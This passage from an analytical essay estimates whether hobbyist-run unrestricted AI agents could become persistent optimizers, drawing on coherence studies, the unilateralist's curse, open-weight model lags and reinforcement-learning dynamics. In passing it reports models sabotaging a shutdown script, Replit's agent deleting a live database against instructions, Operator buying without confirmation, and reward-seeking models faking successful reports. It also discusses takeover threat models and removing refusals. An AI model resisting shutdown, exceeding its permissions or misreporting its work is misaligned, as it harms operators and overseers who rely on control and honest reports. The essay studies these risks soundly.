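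The researchers changed some of their wording. A first reply accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues had described models as becoming more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract applies this only to the models' failures, and the revised blog post uses the term "error incoherence". One researcher apologized for the original blog post and called parts of it sloppy, but stood by the paper.

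The first reply also distinguished consistency between attempts from the consistency of errors within one attempt, which is closer to persistence. Suppose someone starts 30 copies of an agent with the goal of gaining power, and ten turn to cryptocurrency, ten to social media and ten to hacking. Their behavior varies a lot between runs, but each copy might stick to its own approach for a month. Hägele and colleagues' measure compares the outcomes of separate runs, so it can't show whether any one agent would keep going. It can also count goal drift as bias if the agent always drifts toward the same new goal, or as variance if it drifts somewhere different in each run.

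Another objection is that the experiment does not establish why longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors, though the critic who raised it does not dispute the correlation. Comparing long and short answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but a long chain of reasoning may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear with almost any model.

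One number may also reflect several causes of failure. An agent can lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look up something it needs, or choose badly despite having all the relevant information. One critic proposes separating these causes by repeating the relevant information just before a decision, then giving the agent a chance to ask for more. Failures that remain after both changes would be failures of judgment. The critic predicts that forgotten information explains most of the incoherence in long runs, but offers no experimental results.

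The distinction matters for hobbyists because some of these failures are much easier to fix than others. AutoGPT and OpenClaw already repeat the agent's instructions on every call, and they could also repeat facts the agent has discovered if it kept better notes. If forgotten facts cause most of the inconsistency, a better scaffold could noticeably reduce it without any change to the model. Fixing bad judgment would probably require a better model.

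### Other tests of consistency

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) points out that a model may answer inconsistently because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options, not only because it is confused. The paper gives the example of models that sabotaged a script that would have shut them down. Much of this behavior disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task. An agent with several conflicting goals, like ChaosGPT, might therefore behave differently from run to run because its instructions can be read in different ways.

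To reduce these problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then calculated

effective number of positions = e^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of answers in position *k*. An even split between two positions gives 2, and a split of 19 to 1 gives about 1.2. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions. Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples were less consistent, with averages between roughly 1.2 and 2.5.

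One model was trained to write insecure code, like the model in the original experiment on emergent misalignment. When Graham and colleagues asked it to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Another model was trained on harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was. The model seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in many situations rather than to play him consistently. An agent built on such a model could produce alarming text without having a stable character.

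This does not show that every altered model is inconsistent. The two least coherent versions lost 16 and 20 percentage points on the GSM8K math benchmark, so some of their contradictions may reflect general damage to the model. In a small number of trials, mixing harmless data into the training restored normal coherence. Graham and colleagues did not test models altered only to remove refusals, but Fafuła found that abliterated models placed the same bets about as consistently as their originals.

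Graham and colleagues also reanalyzed Hägele and colleagues' raw data. Most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend, with larger models looking more consistent. Both results can be correct, because measures of consistency can respond very differently to the same improvement.

A measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, shows how. For a task that an agent passes in a share *p* of its attempts, they define

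outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

| Success rate | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 |

As an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 99%, its results become more consistent, but its remaining errors become more incoherent. Outcome consistency is more useful for judging whether an agent is likely to do the same thing again, and error incoherence for working out why it failed.

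Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, even though accuracy had risen. Their reliability score combines an agent's consistency, its ability to cope with small changes and faults, and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. All three would matter to an operator who planned to leave an agent alone for weeks.

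Agents can also be reliably wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared 8,000 runs by four models on 200 questions. The open-weight Llama 3.1 70B varied the most, averaging 4.2 different sequences of actions per question, compared with 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On easy questions, consistent behavior usually went with correct answers. On hard questions, models behaved consistently in 61 cases, and their answers were wrong in 52 of them. The models averaged less than 40% accuracy on these hard questions, so a high failure rate was to be expected. Still, the result shows that errors on difficult tasks are not always random.

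### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's essay considers the possibility that a less coherent agent could still be more effective. He suggests that, roughly,

effective capability = total capability × share of it used coherently

Suppose one agent has a capability of 10 and uses 80% of it coherently, which gives an effective capability of 8. Another has a capability of 100 but uses only 30% of it coherently, which gives 30. The second agent is much less coherent but nearly four times as effective. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity in a hobbyist's agent. Sohl-Dickstein thinks researchers should measure effective capability by experiment.

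One reply to the essay is that arguments about AI takeover still work if "intelligence" means capability multiplied by coherence. An AI that scores high enough on this combined measure could overpower people, whatever the mix of the two. Developers also have reasons to increase both, since an agent that keeps abandoning its work will do poorly in training and in the market. Another reply is that an amoeba may behave more consistently than a person, but people kill huge numbers of amoebas just by cleaning.

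These replies show that incoherence alone would not make a very capable AI safe, but they don't show that a hobbyist can build such an AI. In the amoeba example, the difference in capability is so large that coherence hardly matters, whereas ChaosGPT could not get past its first obstacle. If an agent has modest abilities and incoherence wastes most of them, it could be a nuisance rather than a serious threat.

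The formula can also understate the effect of incoherence. It works best for a goal that an agent can approach gradually, such as collecting followers. If 30% of the agent's effort is useful and the rest is wasted, it makes about 30% as much progress as it would if all its effort were useful. But some of the other 70% may undo earlier work, and a long project that a single mistake can ruin would almost certainly fail.

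### When the goal is harmful

Hägele and colleagues measured errors against the intended task, such as giving a correct answer or writing a working program. If an operator tells an agent to cause harm, causing harm is the intended task. Bias then means consistently departing from what the operator wants, and variance means carrying it out inconsistently. Both kinds of error may be good for everyone else.

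By this standard, a model that always refuses a harmful task has an error-incoherence of 0, because it fails the operator in the same way every time. If someone removes its refusals and it then succeeds in 30% of attempts, its error-incoherence rises to 0.3. An uncensored agent that fails less consistently than the original could therefore be more dangerous.

Randomness offers some protection against an agent carrying out a long plan. An agent that starts a different project each time it runs is unlikely to finish any of them, and one that makes unpredictable mistakes will struggle to build on its earlier work. We don't know how much protection this provides over weeks. The programming agents in Hägele and colleagues' experiment had at most an hour, and their scaffold had no special way to correct errors. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a long run unless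 something corrects it, so an agent that can test its results and undo mistakes might be much steadier.

Random failures do little to prevent harm that takes only one or two actions, such as MJ Rathbun's post about Shambaugh. An agent can also do damage that has nothing to do with its goal. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An unrestricted agent might do the same with nobody in a position to stop it. The operator could easily be the first victim, since the agent has more access to their files, money and accounts than to anyone else's.

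Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal from its training. They attribute bias partly to a model missing its training objective and partly to the objective itself being wrong. They worry that a wrong objective would account for most of the error as models become more capable, because the other sources would shrink. A hobbyist who deliberately chooses a destructive goal creates a similar problem through the agent's instructions. A better model would be more dangerous in that case because it would make fewer random mistakes and follow the instructions more closely.

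## Whether many attempts make one success likely

An agent whose mistakes vary from run to run will occasionally succeed, while one that makes the same mistake every time never will. If thousands of people run agents whose mistakes vary, one of them may see a success. The selection argument is that, for this reason, some hobbyist will probably build a persistent optimizer eventually, even if nearly all hobbyists' agents achieve nothing. Whether that is right depends on how much the attempts have in common and on how likely a single attempt is to succeed, which nobody knows.

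### Three premises

The argument needs three things to be true:

- Many people build unrestricted agents.
- Their agents differ in how steadily and effectively they pursue a goal.
- The outcome for everyone else depends on the most goal-directed agent, not the average one.

Many people use uncensored models, but the number building agents is unknown. At least 43% of the 1,643 projects that 10a Labs found are for chat, role-play or stories. The agents differ in their goals and scaffolds, but less in their models, most of which come from four families. Variation alone is little evidence that one will succeed, because even the most goal-directed of a thousand weak agents may be weak.

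The claim that one agent is enough fits some harms better than others. One agent could release something that nobody can take back. But with fraud or harassment, a single persistent agent would be one more offender, and the total damage would depend on how many offenders there were.

The Center for AI Safety relied on this premise when it commented on ChaosGPT in its newsletter. The Center assumed a capable AI, whereas the selection argument requires an explanation of how hobbyists would get one.

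The same newsletter summarizes a paper by the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection will act on AI systems because they compete and vary, and that selfish systems usually have an advantage. His argument mainly concerns companies and militaries, which repeatedly keep what works and build on it. When a thousand hobbyists each try something once, the process is closer to a lottery. It starts to resemble evolution only when they copy one another's best work, as ChaosGPT's operator did with AutoGPT. Even then, they may copy the most famous agents rather than those that pursue a goal well, much as survival in Spore.fun depended on hype.

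If coherence is as strong a constraint as Sohl-Dickstein thinks, highly goal-directed agents would be rare, perhaps too rare for a few thousand builders to produce one by chance. Some of his critics think a human level of coherence would be enough in a very capable AI. More agents would then be coherent enough, but they would still need to be very capable.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) formalizes the idea that one person's decision can be enough to cause harm. It describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each can only roughly estimate the action's value. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it.

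One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought rabbits to Australia.

Suppose each member of a group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good. The chance that one member holds back is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *N* members hold back is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

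1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the action's true value is −1 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The average of ten such estimates would be positive less than 0.1% of the time. The group does badly because its highest estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to rise as the group grows.

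Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be more reluctant to act when many others could act too. In one version of their model, a member of a group of four should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. This might restrain a well-meaning researcher but won't restrain someone who wants the harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that many things already hold lone actors back, including punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It also argues that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor in areas such as weapons technology, where the dangers are widely understood. A commenter adds that the conclusion fails if people aren't acting for the common good.

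This limits how much we can learn from the curse about ChaosGPT, whose operator's motives are unknown. The formula works for any motive, because it requires only that each person has some chance of acting. But in the original examples, deciding to act is nearly the same as succeeding, since anyone who had rabbits could release them. We can use the curse to predict that someone will tell an agent to destroy humanity, as someone did within a week of AutoGPT's release, but not whether the agent will make any progress.

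### The same formula for persistent agents

The formula can also describe success if *p* stands for the chance that one project produces a persistent optimizer. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000. For 1,643 independent projects, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,643 ≈ 15%

| Chance of success per project | At least one success in 1,643 projects | At least one success in 100,000 projects |
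|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 81% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.16% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.002% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

All these chances per project are invented, and the table shows how much the result depends on them. The lack of a known success barely narrows them down. Nobody has examined all 1,643 projects for a persistent optimizer, and even finding none would be good evidence only against a success rate above about 1 in 550. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of finding none.

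The number of projects is also too high for this purpose, because it includes chat, role-play and storytelling programs. Without them, at most about 940 projects remain, and the 15% falls to 9%. On the other hand, one person can run an agent hundreds of times. Those runs share a model, a scaffold and a set of instructions, so they add fewer independent chances than there are runs.

### Zero chances and shared failures

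More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success. A million people running the 2023 shopping agent built on Vicuna would have bought nothing, because it could not format its replies. A persistent optimizer may also need a minimum level of several skills at once, and below that level more builders would not make success more likely.

Another problem is that projects built on the same model can fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a popular open-weight model is good enough to support a persistent optimizer. Suppose also that each project built on it has a 1 in 100 chance of success if the model is good enough, and no chance otherwise. The average chance per project is still 1 in 10,000. But the chance of at least one success can't exceed 1%, however many people try, whereas it would be 15% for 1,643 independent projects at those odds.

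If the model is good enough, about 16 of the 1,643 projects would succeed. So shared weaknesses make it less likely that any project succeeds, but if one does, others are more likely to succeed too. An effort to find and stop a single dangerous agent might then miss the others.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a similar risk for copies of one agent. All the copies face the same situation, so adding more doesn't spread the risk. If they all take an action the situation doesn't reward, none survives.

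Hobbyist agents are only partly independent of one another. Builders write different instructions and make different mistakes in their scaffolds, but they can't do much about a weakness in the model they all downloaded. Each new open-weight model gives all of them another chance, so the number of capable models released may be a better guide to the number of independent attempts than the number of projects is.

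### How much better the best agent gets

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so we can also ask how goal-directed the best of *N* agents would be. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 independent draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,000,000 is about 4.9.

If agents' abilities vary the way men's heights do, a huge increase in the number of hobbyists would make the best agent only moderately better. If men's heights average 175 centimeters with a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of 1,000 men would typically be about 198 centimeters tall, and the tallest of a million would be only about 11 centimeters taller.

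We don't know whether agents vary in this way. A long project requires several skills, and when their effects multiply, a few agents can do far better than the rest. The best of a million agents could then be several times as good as the best of a thousand. But the model's limits narrow these differences, because a scaffold can't draw out an ability that the model doesn't have.

### How far behind open-weight models are

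The best model a hobbyist can download and run sets that limit. In early December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, and the closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Kimi was about three months behind closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was almost six months behind.

Other measures show similar lags. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the lag on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

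It is unclear whether the gap is closing. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day of its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and then grew.

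Even if open-weight models stay equally far behind closed models, hobbyists' agents will improve quickly, because closed models keep improving. If the lag stays between three and seven months, people will be able to download a model by the summer of 2027 that matches the best public closed models of December 2026. Open-weight models can already do serious damage in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

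### Hardware and missing knowledge

Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but few people can run them at home. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, 375 times as much as the 8-billion-weight models that hobbyists mostly use. Holding the weights alone would require 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

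A hobbyist can rent that hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. In the second case, the company can close the account, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT's. A large model's size also makes it harder for an agent to spread. To run its own copy of Kimi on another machine, an agent needs 1.5 terabytes of suitable memory there, while a small model fits on a laptop. The agent could copy only its scaffold and keep using a hosted model, but then every copy would depend on the same company.

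Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, also tried to limit what the model could do by removing cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model that would be better at hacking than any existing one.

In the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded most of the time and did better than its predecessor.

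Missing knowledge is harder to restore than missing compliance, because removing a model's refusals only lets it use what it already knows, while teaching it something new takes further training. An agent can make up for some gaps by searching the web, and K3.1 Pro can take in up to a million tokens at a time. Moonshot's filtering was also aimed at one kind of skill, so there is no reason to expect it to make an agent worse at keeping a goal, earning money or recovering from mistakes.

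### Better models or more builders

Better models can matter more than more builders. Suppose agents' ability to pursue a goal is normally distributed, and a persistent optimizer needs to be 5 standard deviations above today's average. About 1 agent in 3.5 million would be good enough, so the chance of finding at least one among 1,643 independent agents would be about 0.05%.

If a better open-weight model raises every agent by 1.5 standard deviations, the threshold is only 3.5 standard deviations above the new average. About 1 agent in 4,300 passes it, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 32%. Without the better model, reaching 32% would take more than 1.3 million agents. If the models improve by another 1.5 standard deviations, about 37 of the 1,643 agents would pass.

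The standard deviations in this example are invented, and the calculation ignores the shared weaknesses discussed above. But its general pattern agrees with the *GAIA* results, in which better models seemed to account for much of the gain and switching scaffolds barely changed GPT-4.1's score. That comparison covered only two scaffolds, too few to show how much hobbyists' designs vary. Still, a model release can improve thousands of agents at once, because their builders only have to load the new model.

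### Where persistence comes from

Hobbyists mostly change what a model will agree to do and which instructions it receives, and rarely train it to finish long tasks. Developers train models to do that through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. This could make a model persistent even if its developer didn't intend it.

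The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, shows how. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and success / average success

Suppose a model tries a second approach after a failure in 10% of its attempts. Attempts that include a second approach succeed 60% of the time and the others 30%, so the average success rate is 33%. The covariance between trying a second approach and succeeding is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share that includes a second approach rises by 0.027 / 0.33, or about 8 percentage points, to 18% after one round. It reaches 31% after two rounds and 47% after three. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction.

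*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation in a small simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of a model's actions. A second trait that didn't affect reward still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions. Training could not increase the trait if no action showed it at the start. A developer therefore can't select for persistence until the model shows some, but after that persistence can grow quickly.

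Varied training may especially favor general habits. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to compare two ways an AI can learn to get high scores. It can learn the particular skill each task requires, or it can learn to reason about what the grader wants (reward-seeking). Every kind of task gives practice in reward-seeking, so with enough kinds of tasks it can come to dominate even if it was rare at the start, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over well between tasks. *Physics of RL* lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at either way of scoring well doesn't help with the other.

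The same reasoning could apply to other habits that help in many tasks, such as looking for a new route after a failure. That habit isn't sinister. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic probably transfers well too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops this kind of reasoning into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it against actual language model training. That persistence grows in this way is a plausible guess for now, but such measurements could eventually test it.

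The evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is mixed. In July, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it can. They took versions of a model from different stages of training, taught each one that its grader and another authority wanted different things, and tracked which side it favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar experiment on the open model Olmo 3 that did not show the effect. Reinforcement learning doesn't produce the same motives in every model, and a hobbyist can't assume that a downloaded model seeks reward.

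A reward-seeking model would also be unreliable for someone with a destructive goal. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that such a model might behave exactly as intended because it expects a grader to catch it cheating. A hobbyist's scaffold usually has no grader. The model might still work hard on the operator's goal as if it were going to be scored, or it might only try to make its reports look successful. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' misbehavior as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles an attempt to do well in training and tests.

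AI agents can be persistent without a hostile motive or a hobbyist behind them. In *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, Ward (2026) recounts how mainstream models from at least three labs entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. If developers' training makes open-weight models persistent too, a hobbyist has to add only a goal. Nobody has shown whether that persistence would remain after the model's refusals are removed, or whether it would extend to a goal the model's training opposed.

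### What stops an agent before it succeeds

Even a capable agent needs time, and it may end before it succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each week of ending because its operator loses interest or a host closes its account. Its chance of lasting a year is 0.95^52, or about 7%. If a project needs the full year and would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, its chance falls to about 1 in 144,000. The chance of at least one success in 1,643 independent projects then falls from 15% to about 1%.

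These risks probably don't fall equally on all agents. Operators are most likely to give up on agents that achieve nothing, and they have a reason to keep running one that makes money or gains access to other systems. Loss of interest therefore removes many weak agents but may not stop a successful one. Hosts have the opposite effect if they notice the damage, because they have more reason to close an agent's accounts when it causes more harm.

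The unilateralist's curse can also work against an agent. Bostrom and colleagues note that when a plan needs everyone's cooperation, any one participant can spoil it. An agent that depends on a server, a hosted model, a payment service and a social media account can be stopped by any of four companies. If each has an independent 20% chance of cutting the agent off, the agent has a 0.8^4, or about 41%, chance of keeping all four. An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computer avoids two of these companies. As open-weight models improve, hosts will lose some of their control unless the best models remain too large to run at home.

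Defenders can use open-weight models as well as closed models that are several months ahead of them. Moonshot argues that its models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. But a better model protects a system only if someone uses it there and installs the fixes. The Firefox attacks worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' computers. Many exposed Ollama servers kept running versions with known flaws for months, so an agent looking for targets would not always need to outperform the best defenders.
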